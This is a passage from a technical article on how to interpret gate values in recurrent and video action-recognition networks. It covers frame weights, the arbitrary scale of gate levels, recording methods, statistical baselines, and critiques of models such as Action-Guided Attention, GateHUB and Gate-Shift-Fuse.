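| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| Frame 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 |

Frame 1 has twice the gate value of frame 4 but only about a sixth of its weight, because the wide-open gate at frame 2 erased most of the earlier state. The weights add up to 1 if the initial state is included. The four frames have a total weight of 0.935, and the rest belongs to the initial state, which is zero in most networks and so contributes nothing.

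A constant gate value between 0 and 1 gives later frames more weight than earlier ones. If the gate is 0.5 at each of 16 steps, the last frame has a weight of 0.5 and the first about 0.000015. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) points out that in recurrences of this type, the same product of later gates that shrinks an early frame's weight also scales the learning signal that reaches an early gate, so the network may get little training signal about what to admit early in a sequence.

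The weights still need to be corrected for the size of each frame's value. If x_2 is 0.1 and x_3 is 2, frame 2 contributes 0.729 × 0.1 = 0.073 and frame 3 contributes 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, so frame 3 contributes more despite its smaller weight.

The idea is older than the current linear models. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) used products of forget gates to score each word's contribution to an LSTM's final state. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave the full formula, in which the weight of a step is its input gate times every later forget gate, with a separate weight for each channel. Because an LSTM's input and forget gates are independent, these weights can add up to more than 1.

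### Why the weights are exact for some networks and not for a GRU

In the linear recurrence, x_t comes from frame t alone. Once the gate values are known, the final state is exactly the weighted sum in the table. In a GRU, the candidate c_t takes the place of x_t. The same formula gives the correct weight for each candidate, but this is not the weight of frame t, because c_t also depends on the old state.

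The weight the formula gives a frame can differ completely from that frame's actual contribution. Suppose a single GRU unit starts at 0 and keeps both gates fully open, so that each new state is the candidate, tanh(input + old state). If three frames supply inputs of 1, 0 and 0, the state is 0.76, then 0.64, then 0.57. The formula gives the third frame a weight of 1 and the first frame a weight of 0. But the final state would have been 0 if the first input had been 0, so its entire value comes from the first frame. The formula is a good approximation only when little of the old state enters the candidate, for instance because the reset gate is near 0.

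*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) presents minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gate and candidate don't depend on the old state. It therefore needs no reset gate, and the weights computed from its gate values are the candidates' exact shares of the output.

Levy and colleagues similarly removed the old state from the LSTM's candidate, but kept it in the gates, and retrained the network on language tasks. In their larger language-modelling setup, the simplified network reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 76.0, compared with 78.8 for the full LSTM and 126.1 for a network without gates. On translation, where higher scores are better, the simplified network scored 37.84, the LSTM 38.19 and the network without gates 26.52. A weighted sum can therefore do much of what an LSTM does on these tasks. However, the retrained network's weights explain only that network,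 not what the original LSTM relied on, and the tasks did not include video.

The selective state-space layers in recent video models also give exact weights, because their output is linear in the inputs once the gate values are fixed. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses this fact to rewrite a Mamba layer as a form of attention. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, give the weight of an earlier step j in the output at step i as

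C_i × (Ā_(j+1) × … × Ā_i) × B̄_j

Here B̄ scales what enters the state, Ā is the fraction that survives a step, and C reads the state out. B̄ and C can be negative, so these weights can be too, and they need not add up to 1. Wolf and colleagues also included in the weights the convolution that precedes the recurrence and the gate that follows it. This gave better explanations than the recurrence alone on both image and language tasks. In a video model that scans patches, a researcher can add up the contribution vectors of all patches in a frame and then measure the length of the sum.

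The method has also been applied to Griffin, another model with a gated linear recurrence. Griffin multiplies the old state by a and the new input by both √(1 − a²) and a separate input gate. At a = 0.9, √(1 − a²) is about 0.44, while 1 − a is 0.1, so subtracting the weight on the past from 1 would badly understate how much of the current input enters.

Exact weights describe how a network composed one output. They can't be used to predict what would happen if a frame were different, because the gates would change as well. If a different image in frame 4 had raised that frame's gate from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight of frame 2 would have dropped from 0.729 to 0.081. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) treats the way gates let one input change the effect of another as a central property of LSTMs. The weight of frame 4 measures only what frame 4 adds, not how much of the earlier frames it erases or preserves.

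### Past frames reached through attention

Some networks first combine past frames by attention and then mix the result with the current frame through a gate. If h is the sum of the past frames' value vectors v_j with attention weights α_j, then

o = g α_1 v_1 + g α_2 v_2 + … + (1 − g) e

The weight of past frame j is therefore g × α_j. With g = 0.7 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the past frames get 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14, and the current frame gets 0.30. With the same g and equal attention over 16 past frames, each would get only 0.044, so the current frame would have almost seven times the weight of any single past frame even though the gate favours history. The gate value sets the balance between the current frame and the whole history, so it can't be used to compare the current frame with one earlier moment.

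To compute a past frame's contribution, a researcher again has to multiply each weight by its vector. The attention layer in Tai and colleagues' network has 16 heads, each with its own weights, so the researcher would add up the weighted, projected value vectors over the heads for each frame and then multiply the sum by the gate, channel by channel. The model then passes the attention output through a small nonlinear network and adds the result back to that output. This added term depends on all the past frames at once and doesn't divide among them, so it has to be reported separately. Tai and colleagues do not report this calculation, but it follows from their equations.

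The split also covers only the content each frame supplies. In this network, the attention weights depend on the action predictions for past frames, so an earlier frame can change another frame's weight while contributing little content itself.

### The level of a gate can be arbitrary

Two networks can make identical predictions with different gate values. Suppose a network has one mixing gate with a single value for all channels, followed by a scale-invariant normalisation step, meaning that multiplying the step's whole input by a positive number leaves its output unchanged.

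Now multiply h by a positive constant a, and e by a positive constant b. Adjust the weights inside the gate so that it computes the same logit as before. The logit is the number that goes into the sigmoid, and it equals log(g / (1 − g)), where log is the natural logarithm. Then add log(b/a) to the logit and call the new gate value g′. The mixture becomes

g′ a h + (1 − g′) b e = k (g h + (1 − g) e), where k = ab / (a(1 − g) + b g)

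The new mixture is the old one multiplied by the positive number k. The normalisation removes k, so every prediction stays the same, apart from a very slight difference caused by the small constant that layer normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero.

With a = 0.25 and b = 1, the added term is log 4, or about 1.39, which raises a gate of 0.5 to 0.8. If h and e had equal norms before the rescaling, history now contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the current frame contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The history share is 50% in both the original and rescaled networks because the changes to the gate and the branch sizes cancel. Judged by gate values alone, the original network appears to balance past and present, while the rescaled one appears to rely mainly on the past.

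In such a network, 0.5 is not a neutral point, and we can't conclude anything from one model having a higher average gate than another. Rescaling does preserve changes in the logit over time, because it adds the same constant to the logit at every frame. Suppose the original gate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so its logit rises from 0 to 1.39. In the rescaled network, the gate rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and its logit from 1.39 to 2.77. The increase in the gate shrinks from 0.30 to 0.14, but the logit rises by 1.39 in both networks. The gate's peaks and troughs also stay at the same frames.

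The equivalence doesn't hold for a gate with a separate value per channel. The factor k depends on g, so channels with different gate values get different factors. If h and e are both (1, 1) and the gates are 0.5 and 0.8, the original mixture is (1, 1), but the same rescaling turns it into (0.40, 0.29). Normalisation can't restore the ratio between the channels because it divides them all by one number. The fixed weights of the next layer can't either, because the factors change from frame to frame.

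The equivalence still holds approximately when all channels have similar gate values, including when all the gates are near 0 and k is close to b, or all are near 1 and k is close to a. Whether or not it holds, a gate of 0.5 gives the two branches equal shares only if their sizes match.

### What to report with a gate value

- **Branch sizes:** the norms of h and e before gating, at every time step. If a normalisation layer follows, measure the gated parts after it as well.
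- **Shares:** the history share from norms and the signed share, both computed before any averaging over channels. A large gap between them means that the branches differ in how well they align with the output, and a negative signed share means that one opposes it.
- **Frame weights:** for a recurrent network, the product of each frame's gate and all later factors, with the weight left on the initial state. For a GRU, label these as weights on candidates and plot the reset gate next to them.
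- **Attention through the gate:** g × α_j for each past frame, on the same axis as 1 − g for the current frame, together with the size of any term that does not split between frames.
- **Logits:** log(g / (1 − g)) at each frame, as a difference from a stated reference such as the clip's median. With many channels, take each channel's logit first and then report the median and spread, since a few gates very close to 0 or 1 can dominate a mean.

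## Recording a gate and following it through a video

To compute shares or logits for real footage, a researcher first has to save the gate values while a trained model processes the video. This takes a few lines of code. Errors are more likely to come from running the model in training mode, averaging too early, or matching a gate value to the wrong moment in the video than from the saving code.

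### Making the recording

The model should run in evaluation mode. In training mode, many networks apply dropout, which sets a new random selection of features to zero at each step. Tai and colleagues trained their anticipation model on EPIC-Kitchens-100 with a dropout rate of 0.6, so in training mode its gate would give different values each time it received the same frames. In networks that use batch normalisation, training mode also rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, so one clip's gate values would depend on the other clips. Evaluation mode switches dropout off and fixes the statistics. Running a clip twice should then give the same values, and the model's accuracy should match the published figure. If the accuracy doesn't match, the researcher has probably cropped, scaled or sampled the frames differently.

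Most deep-learning libraries support hooks, functions that run whenever a chosen layer produces its output and can save a copy of that output. The best place for a hook is just before the sigmoid, where it saves logits, because in the common 16-bit number format a gate value above about 0.9998 rounds to 1 and its logit can't be recovered.

The recording should keep the full tensor, with a separate value for every clip, time step and channel, and for every layer and picture position if the gate has them. This takes less storage than one might expect. For the 9,668 action segments in the EPIC-Kitchens-100 validation set, 30 frames per segment and 2,048 channels make 594 million values, or about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. The same run should save the norms of both branches, the model's predictions and the time of each frame, because these can't be recovered from the gate values alone.

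A model with a memory needs its frames in order, an empty memory at the start of each clip, and clips as long as those it was trained on.

The last step is to line up the recording with the annotations. Each time step gets a label (an action or background) and its distance in seconds from the nearest annotated start and end. The sampling rate limits how precise this alignment can be. At one frame per second, an action shorter than a second can fall between two frames. In a model that works on chunks, one chunk can contain the end of an action and the start of the background. Leaving such chunks out is safer than forcing a label on them.

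### What an average hides

Two channels with gates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean gate as two channels with gates of 0.5. If the 0.1 and 0.9 swap when an action starts, both features change their main source, but the mean stays at 0.5.

A change in the mean is also ambiguous. In a gate with 2,048 channels, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 could come from every channel rising by 0.05, or from 128 channels rising by 0.8 while the other 1,920 stay the same.

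A heat map with one row per channel and one column per time step avoids this problem. The rows need a sensible order, for instance by how much each channel changes when an action starts. The researcher should choose the order using half of the clips and draw the map from the other half, because even noise looks like a pattern once it is sorted.

Saturation counts are a more compact way to summarize a gate over a whole dataset. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, applied them to language models that predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They then plotted each gate as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it spent in these two ranges. A gate that is almost always open or almost always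 shut is near a corner of the plot, and one that stays between 0.1 and 0.9 is near the origin.

In their LSTM, several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so those units kept nearly everything they had stored. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no unit worked from the current character alone. A single average over all the forget gates would have hidden both facts.

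What a saturation count means depends on the convention for the gate. In the GRU as Karpathy and colleagues write it, a right-saturated update gate replaces the old state. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applies the same counts to a GRU with the opposite convention, where a right-saturated update gate preserves the old state. In that network, a few units were also right-saturated for a larger fraction of the time when the input expressions were longer, so counts from 10-frame and 30-frame clips are not directly comparable.

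Saturation counts don't record the order of a gate's values. A channel that flips between 0.05 and 0.95 at every frame gets the same counts as one that switches once, halfway through the video, so it helps to count the switches as well. The thresholds are also arbitrary in any network where rescaling can shift the whole gate without changing the predictions.

### How Action-Guided Attention works

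The model of Tai and colleagues, Action-Guided Attention, predicts an action one second before it starts. On EPIC-Kitchens-100, it receives 30 frames, one per second, and processes each as follows:

1. A fixed backbone and a trained encoder turn the frame into a vector e of 2,048 features.
2. A queue holds the feature vectors of up to 16 preceding frames, along with the action prediction the model made at each of them.
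3. Attention combines the stored frames. The keys come from the stored predictions, the values from the stored features, and the query from a running average of all earlier predictions.
4. A small nonlinear network refines the result, which gives the history vector h.
5. Another small network takes h and e and computes a gate g with 2,048 channels. The output is g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ e, so 1 means history.
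6. A classifier turns the output into a new prediction, which joins the queue.

In the running average, the latest prediction has a weight of 0.8, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.032. Frames are one second apart and each prediction is for one second ahead, so the latest stored prediction is for the current moment. The query therefore mostly encodes the action that the model predicted for the current moment, and attention looks up earlier frames whose predictions match it according to a learned measure. The model uses the current frame only at the gate, not in this lookup.

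Tai and colleagues measured the effect of each component by mean top-5 recall. This is the share of each action class's examples for which the model places the correct class among its five highest-scoring predictions, averaged over classes. Recall was 15.9% with ordinary attention over past frames, 18.2% with action-guided attention but no gate, and 18.8% with both action-guided attention and the gate.

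The version without a gate adds h to e, which is almost the same as fixing every gate value at 0.5. A gate of 0.5 gives half the sum, and the layer normalisation at the start of the classifier removes the factor of one half. The ablation therefore compares the learned gate with an even split. It can't show whether the gain comes from gate values that change over time or from fixed values that differ between channels, since a channel that always takes 80% from history would also differ from an even split. Training a version with one learned constant per channel would distinguish the two. The network that computes the gate also adds about 3.1 million weights, which could account for some of the gain.

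The 0.6-point gain isn't much larger than the effect of changing routine settings. When Tai and colleagues changed the weight of the latest prediction from 0.2 to 0.8, recall varied between 18.4% and 18.8% with no clear trend. Lengthening the queue from 16 frames to 30 lowered recall to 18.0%.

They also run two analyses of the attention rather than the gate. In the forward analysis, they give the attention layer a single action as the query and a set of actions as keys, then read off the weights. With "close fridge" as the query, most of the weight goes to "take food". These artificial inputs put all the probability on one action, and the model works less well with inputs like that. Reducing its own predictions to the single top action at test time lowered recall from 18.8% to 17.5%.

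The backward analysis keeps the frames fixed and adjusts the past predictions, step by step, until a chosen action becomes the top prediction. To make "take pan" the top prediction in one clip, the procedure raised the probabilities of earlier actions such as "put pan" and "take ladle". It succeeded on 30 validation samples where the chosen action was already among the top ten. Recording the gate before and after the adjustment would take little extra work. Since the current frame stays the same, any change in the gate would have to come from the past predictions.

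In a robustness test, Tai and colleagues replaced a growing random share of the past predictions with uniform distributions over all actions, and recall fell steadily by 2.5 points to 16.3%. Identical predictions produce identical keys, so attention over them becomes a plain average of the stored frames. The loss therefore roughly measures how much choosing among past frames helps, but we can infer little from it about how much having a history helps at all.

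### Does the gate follow the actions?

Tai and colleagues plot the average gate value for two video sequences, with annotated actions in colour and background in black. They report that the value tends to rise during background, where the gate preserves past information, and to fall when an action occurs. The training objective does not specify where actions begin or end, so they describe this behaviour as emerging from the anticipation task.

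The interpretation fits the equation, and it makes sense for a cook's next step to depend on the last few actions when the current frame shows only an empty worktop. But two sequences are a very small sample when one validation set has 9,668 segments. The plot also averages over channels, and Tai and colleagues didn't clamp the gate to see whether the predictions would change. For a clip from an older edition of the kitchen dataset, they say the gate retained the evidence needed to predict "put plate" rather than "take plate", but they show only frames and predictions, not gate values.

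"Without boundary supervision" also needs qualifying, because the training labels are tied to particular moments and so indicate when actions happen, even though no label applies to the gate itself. EGTEA Gaze+, another dataset in the same paper, labels only the action to be predicted and none of the frames before it. If a gate trained on that dataset also rose during background, the case for emergence would be stronger.

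Several other mechanisms could produce the same two plots. For example, the gate might only be detecting background. It receives the current frame's features, and a frame with no hands or objects in use is probably easy to recognise. The gate would then rise whether or not the history contained anything useful.

The gate might instead respond to changes in the picture. *Rethinking the State Update Gate for Long-Sequence Recurrent 3D Reconstruction* (2026) describes a gate, used to build 3D scenes from video, that depends on how much a frame's features differ from the previous frame's. This gate involves no actions, but on a kitchen video a gate of this kind could appear to follow them, because hands, objects and the camera tend to move more when the cook is doing something.

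A third possibility is that the gate compensates for the length of the history vector, which is an average of past frames and gets shorter when those frames differ. The average of 16 vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they are identical and 0.25 if they are at right angles to each other. Plotting history's share of the output next to the gate would show whether this happens.

Some of these readings make different predictions for particular moments in a video:

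| Reading | Action starts after background | One action directly follows another | Background has lasted over 16 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate preserves useful history | Gate falls | Little change | Gate falls back, since no action is left in the queue |
| Gate detects background | Gate falls | Little change | Gate stays high |
| Gate marks transitions | Brief change, then a return | Brief change, then a return | Gate stays at its usual level |
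| Gate responds to picture change | Gate falls if the picture changes more | Gate follows the picture | Gate follows camera movement |

### Averages aligned to boundaries

A researcher can test these predictions by averaging the gate around many action boundaries instead of looking at single videos. For every annotated action start in the validation set, they take the gate's logits from, say, five seconds before to five seconds after, and subtract the clip's median so that clips with a high overall gate don't dominate. Averaging over all the starts gives one curve per channel. Starts that follow background, starts that follow another action, and action ends each need a separate average.

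The first frame of each clip must be excluded from the analysis. The queue is still empty, and the model sets the attention output to a zero vector, so even a gate of 0.9 brings in nothing from the past. The queue then takes 16 frames to fill, so only 14 of the 30 frames have a complete history. If the gate drifts upwards as the queue fills, the drift could look like a response to events that usually happen late in a clip. Every clip also stops one second before the target action starts, so a frame's position in the clip is related to its distance from an action boundary.

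A time-shuffled baseline shows how large a pattern would appear by chance. The researcher pairs each clip's gate values with the action boundaries of a randomly chosen other clip, computes the aligned average, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The pairing keeps the gate's smoothness and any drift over the clip, and breaks only the link between the gate and its own video. Shuffling individual frames would be a poor choice because it destroys that smoothness and makes even an accidental slope look exceptional.

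Suppose the average logit drops by 0.5 when an action starts. If 95% of the shuffled drops lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the gate responds to something that happens at the start of actions. If the shuffled drops cluster around 0.4, most of the effect comes from the position in the clip. The same comparison works for single channels. With 2,048 channels, about 100 would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so the count in the real data has to be well above the count in the shuffled data.

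Neighbouring clips aren't independent. EPIC-Kitchens-100 averages one segment every four seconds, so a 30-second clip covers seven or eight segments, and the same boundary appears in several clips. Error bars should come from resampling whole videos, because treating all 9,668 segments as independent would make the bars far too narrow.

Even if the gate is clearly higher in background frames than in action frames, the cause may be how much the picture changes from one frame to the next. To control for this, the researcher can compare action and background frames that differ equally from the frame before. If the gate is still higher in the background frames, picture change does not fully explain the difference.

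### The Information Discrimination Unit

Lee and colleagues compared gate values with labels over many sequences. In their modified GRU, the Information Discrimination Unit, each new chunk changes the gate values for all the older ones, so a recording needs two time axes, one for the moment of prediction and one for the past chunk. With 16 chunks in the window and 512 hidden units, each prediction produces 8,192 update-gate values. The activations over 400 stored frames in *Fine-grained Action Segmentation using the Semi-Supervised Action GAN* are also for one moment of prediction, so they form a single row of such a recording.

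Lee and colleagues also plotted the average update gate for windows in which 11 to 15 chunks showed the current action. As in the windows with one to five relevant chunks, the gate's values were similar to the relevance scores.

Lee and colleagues also published a comparison that helps explain the source of this behaviour. The full unit's embedding layer has one objective that pulls chunks with the same label together and another that makes each chunk's features predict its action label. When they removed this layer but still gave the gates the present chunk, the update gate remained high even for the oldest chunks in the window, which had little relevance. The gate therefore needed supervised features as well as the present chunk to follow the labels, whereas Tai and colleagues report a pattern that arose without any supervision aimed at the gate or its inputs.

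On THUMOS-14, the version without the embedding layer already had more than half of the full unit's accuracy gain, even though its gate didn't follow relevance. Adding the layer raised mean average precision by 0.7 points with only the label-prediction objective, by 0.8 with only the objective that pulls chunks together, and by 1.4 with both. The better model here does have a gate that looks sensible next to the labels, but a model can get most of the accuracy gain without one.

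Relevance and recency are also hard to tell apart in these plots. The relevant chunks are always the most recent ones in the window, so the relevance curve rises towards the present, and any gate that favours recent chunks will resemble it. The update gate has no direct information about a chunk's age, but chunks a fraction of a second apart usually look alike, so a gate that measures visual similarity to the present chunk would also rise towards the present. Windows in which an action stops and then resumes would be a better test. A gate that tracks the action should be high for the early chunks, low during the interruption, and high again at the end.

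### GateHUB

Chen, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *GateHUB*, apply a gate to a much longer history, 1,024 frames covering 256 seconds, again for online detection. Each history frame gets a single number z between 0 and 1 from a sigmoid. The model converts it to a gating score

G = log(z) + z

and adds G to the frame's attention score before the softmax. Adding G inside the exponential has the same effect as multiplying the frame's unnormalised weight by z × e^z. The factor is 0.11 for z = 0.1, about 1 for z = 0.57, and 2.21 for z = 0.9, with an upper limit of e, or 2.72.

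Chen and colleagues describe a factor above 1 as enhancing a frame and a factor below 1 as suppressing it. This holds before normalisation, but the softmax then divides by the total over all frames. If three frames have equal attention scores and factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, the frame with 1.5 gets a weight of 0.23, down from 0.33 without the gate. A gating score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of the other frames, and a plot should show the difference from their average or the final weights.

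Across all history frames, Chen and colleagues found gating scores from −9.5 to just under 1.0 and attention scores from −0.1 to 0.6. After exponentiation, differences in attention score can change the ratio of two frames' weights by a factor of about 2 at most, while the gate can change it by a factor of about 36,000, so frame selection in this layer depends almost entirely on the gate. Among four example frames, the one with the highest attention score (0.22) had a gating score of −2.49, and the one with the lowest (0.05) had a gating score of 0.98. These attention scores come from a model trained with the gate, though, so we can't infer from them how well attention would select frames on its own.

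In the equations, the gate for a history frame depends on that frame's features and how long ago it occurred, but not on the current frame's features. The equations therefore support a narrower claim than that of Chen and colleagues, who say the gate rates how informative each history frame is for predicting the current one. The query in this attention layer is learned and stays the same for every video, and the network combines the current frame with the encoded history only in a later part. A frame of a cheering crowd from a minute ago therefore gets the same score whether the current frame shows a dive or a billiards shot. The Information Discrimination Unit can score the crowd frame differently in the two cases because its gates take the present chunk as an input.

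A general rating can still be useful. In each of the six THUMOS-14 videos that Chen and colleagues illustrate, the labelled actions all come from one sport, so any frame with a listed action is likely to help. Their examples fit this. The most suppressed frames mostly show spectators, or athletes walking around or talking to an interviewer, and the most enhanced frames mostly show an action in progress or about to start. In a basketball video, however, some informative frames are among the most suppressed, which they attribute to the action being far from the camera.

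These examples come from the two ends of the ranking. The paper and its supplement don't plot the gate over time, so it is unclear how the gate behaves on the many frames in between or how sharply it changes when an action starts. Their only plots over time show the model's confidence in the correct action, with and without the gate.

Removing the gate and retraining lowered mean average precision on THUMOS-14 from 70.7% to 69.6%. Keeping only log(z) or only z in the gating score gave 70.5% in both cases, so the evidence that the model needs both terms is a difference of 0.2 points. Removing the position information, which encodes a frame's age, from the gate gave 70.3%, so the gate kept over half of its 1.1-point gain without it. Giving each attention head its own gate lowered the score to 68.0%, worse than having no gate, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

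Anyone who records this gate over time should check which features the model uses. In one version of GateHUB, the features of a history frame also use the two seconds of video after it, once those have arrived. The gate for a frame can then respond to an action that starts up to two seconds later. On a plot, the model would seem to anticipate the action, although it would already have received the frames that show it.

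### Gate plots from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still publish gate values, though mostly as pictures of selected examples. *RoPeSLR* (2026) shows gate maps from five layers of a video generation model. The maps follow the outlines of an aeroplane and the edge of a runway, and the outlines become clearer over ten stages of generation. These stages are part of removing noise from the whole video, so the maps show when the gate begins to reflect the layout of the scene during generation. They don't show how the gate changes between video frames.

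*State Space Prompting via Gathering and Spreading Spatio-Temporal Information for Video Understanding* (2025) is closer to action recognition. It adapts VideoMamba, a pretrained state-space model, by adding small learned inputs called prompts, and plots what it calls the update gate for every patch in the last layer. The paper reports that with these prompts, which differ from the static per-frame prompts of an earlier method, high gate values fall on regions that change strongly over time.

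The plot shows B̄, which isn't a mixing gate, so a high value doesn't mean that the layer forgets more of the past. The plot leaves out the later decay factors and the readout C, so a patch near the start of the scan can have a large B̄ and still contribute almost nothing to the final prediction.

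## Comparing gates across layers

When a network has gates in many layers, their values can differ by depth as well as over time. A researcher might then look for a division of labour, such as early layers detecting movement and late layers summarising it. Sudhakaran, Escalera and Lanz (2022) interpret their gates this way in *Gate-Shift-Fuse for Video Action Recognition*. Their network builds on their 2019 design, whose basic unit is the Gate-Shift Module. Both versions place routing gates at ten depths of an image-recognition network.

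### How the Gate-Shift Module works

The starting point is TSN without its motion stream. It only averages frame-by-frame predictions, so it can't use the order of frames. The image network in most of the tests below is BN-Inception, which has ten blocks in sequence, each with four parallel branches. Sudhakaran and colleagues insert one module into one branch of every block. The module takes a feature map X and processes it in five steps:

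1. It splits the channels into two halves.
2. In each half, a single filter covering three frames and 3 × 3 positions computes a number, and tanh turns this number into a gate value g between −1 and 1. Each position in each frame has its own value, which all the channels in that half share.
3. It multiplies X by g to get the gated part, and subtracts the gated part from X to get the residual.
4. It moves the gated part by one time step. In the first half, each frame receives features from the frame before it. In the second half, each frame receives features from the frame after it. Zeros fill the gap at the edge of the clip.
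5. It adds the shifted part to the residual.

If g is 0 everywhere, nothing moves and the module returns X unchanged. Training starts from this state because the filter that computes the gate begins with all its weights at zero. Any positive or negative pattern in the trained gates therefore comes from training.

### What the sign of a gate means

At a single position in the first half of the channels, the five steps reduce to

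Z_t = (1 − g_t) X_t + g_(t−1) X_(t−1)

The gate at frame t sets how much of the current frame stays, and the gate at frame t − 1 sets how much of the previous frame arrives. If the gate has the same value g at both frames, the equation becomes

Z_t = X_t − g (X_t − X_(t−1))

The term in brackets is the change since the previous frame. A negative g exaggerates this change by adding some of it to the current frame, while a positive g subtracts some of it. The table shows the output for a feature that jumps from 2 to 6.

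| Gate | Output | Value after a jump from 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2X_t − X_(t−1) | 10 |
| −0.5 | 1.5X_t − 0.5X_(t−1) | 8 |
| 0 | X_t | 6 |
| 0.5 | average of the two frames | 4 |
| 1 | X_(t−1) | 2 |

A feature that stays at 6 comes out as 6 in every row.

Positive gates smooth features by different amounts. Suppose a feature alternates between 1 and −1. Its output at a frame where it equals 1 is 1 − 2g, which is 0 for g = 0.5 but −0.8 for g = 0.9. The alternation disappears at g = 0.5, but at g = 0.9 it keeps 80% of its strength and is delayed by one frame. A gate near 1 therefore mostly delays the features and does not indicate strong averaging.

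The simplified equation also fails when the gate changes quickly. If the gate is 0 at the previous frame and −1 at the current frame, the output is 2X_t, with nothing from the past. If it is −1 at the previous frame and 0 at the current frame, the output is the difference X_t − X_(t−1). If it is 1 at the previous frame and 0 at the current frame, the output is the sum of the two frames, or twice their average. In the 2022 paper, Sudhakaran and colleagues use these last two cases to explain differencing and averaging. The 2019 paper describes averaging as the case where both gates are 1, but according to its equations, only the neighbouring frame would then remain.

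A changing gate can create apparent movement. If a feature stays at 6 while the gate rises from 0 to 0.5, the output drops to 3. A researcher should therefore check that gate values at neighbouring frames are similar before using the sign rule. The first and last frames need separate treatment because each receives zeros instead of a neighbour's features in one half of the channels.

### Fusion weights change the balance

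Gate-Shift-Fuse keeps the gate and the shift but replaces the sum in step 5 with a mixing gate F between 0 and 1. F multiplies the shifted part, and 1 − F multiplies the residual. It has a separate value for each channel and time step but the same value at every position, so it complements g, which varies over positions but not over the channels in a half. For a steady gate, the output is

Z_t = (1 − F)(1 − g) X_t + F g X_(t−1)

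Dividing the second weight by the first gives the balance between the neighbouring frame and the current one:

F / (1 − F) × g / (1 − g)

The first factor is always positive, so the sign of the balance still comes from g. Its size depends on both numbers.

| g | F | Weight of current frame | Weight of neighbouring frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
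| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With F = 0.5, the balance is the same as with plain summation, but the output is half as large. In the third row, the same gate of −0.5 produces a pure difference, which removes all constant features. Plain summation with a steady gate can't do this because its two weights always add to 1, so constant features pass at full strength. In the last row, a weak gate of 0.2 produces an equal average of the two frames.

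Gates of 0.2 and 0.5 can have the same effect in two layers with different fusion weights. Researchers can compare the sign of g across layers, but to compare its size they also need to record F.

### Negative gates in the lower layers, positive gates in the upper ones

Sudhakaran and colleagues recorded the gate values of Gate-Shift-Fuse with a BN-Inception backbone on Something-Something V1, averaged them over all videos, and plotted a histogram for each of the ten layers. The values are negative in the lower layers and positive in the upper ones.

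Their explanation is that the network first detects change and then aggregates it. The lower layers encode movement by subtracting the features of neighbouring frames, and the upper layers can then average the results over time. They also argue that feature differences work well because a convolutional network's features tolerate small shifts and small changes in appearance.

The equations support the first part of this account in that a negative gate exaggerates change. But whether a lower layer computes a pure difference or only sharpens the current frame depends on F, and the histograms show only g. The argument about tolerance is weaker. Tolerance to small shifts tends to increase with depth, as pooling makes the grid coarser, so by itself it would favour differencing in the upper layers.

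Averaging over videos also hides whether a gate responds to its input. A gate that is always −0.3 and one that varies between −0.9 and 0.3 can have the same average. Plotting how much each gate varies across videos, along with saturation counts, would distinguish these gates.

Another weakness is that an ordinary average counts every position equally. For a steady gate and plain summation, the module's effect is g times the change between frames. Where the background stands still, the change is close to 0, so the gate has almost no effect, whatever its value. Suppose a still background covers 80% of the picture and has gates of −0.4, while a moving hand covers the other 20% and has gates of 0.6. The average is −0.2, even though the layer smooths the hand, which is the only thing moving. Weighting each gate value by the size of the change at its position would correct this.

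The finding also comes from one backbone and one dataset. A network trained on Kinetics, where the order of frames matters less, might learn a different pattern.

### How much accuracy depends on the learned signs

Sudhakaran and colleagues trained five versions of the BN-Inception network on Something-Something V1, using eight frames from each video.

| Gate | Recombination | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
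| Learned | Learned fusion weights | 48.44% |
| Learned | Sum | 47.24% |
| Fixed at −1 | Sum | 45.89% |
| Fixed at 1 | Sum | 45.57% |
| Fixed at 0 | Sum | 17.25% |

The full model is 31.2 points more accurate than the version without exchange between frames. A fixed gate of 1 or −1 accounts for more than 28 of those points. The two fixed versions differ by only 0.3 points, although one exaggerates change in every layer and the other replaces each frame's features with its neighbour's.

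Learning the gate adds 1.35 points over the fixed gate of −1, and learning the fusion weights adds another 1.2. The sign pattern can explain at most the 1.35 points, which also include any effect of the learned gate taking intermediate values, varying between positions, responding to the input or otherwise differing from a fixed gate. The comparison gives one accuracy per version, without the spread over repeated training runs, so small differences such as 0.3 points are weak evidence.

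The Temporal Shift Module in *TSM* (Lin, Gan and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why the sign matters so little. The module moves some channels to neighbouring frames without a gate. A convolution over time multiplies neighbouring frames by weights and adds the results, but TSM leaves this to the image convolution that follows the shift. Training can give that convolution negative weights, so if it receives current features in some channels and past features in others, it can subtract one from the other. A network with every gate fixed at 1 can therefore still detect change.

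A positive gate doesn't show that the network will use a layer's output for averaging, because the gate's sign describes one operation and the next convolution can reverse its effect.

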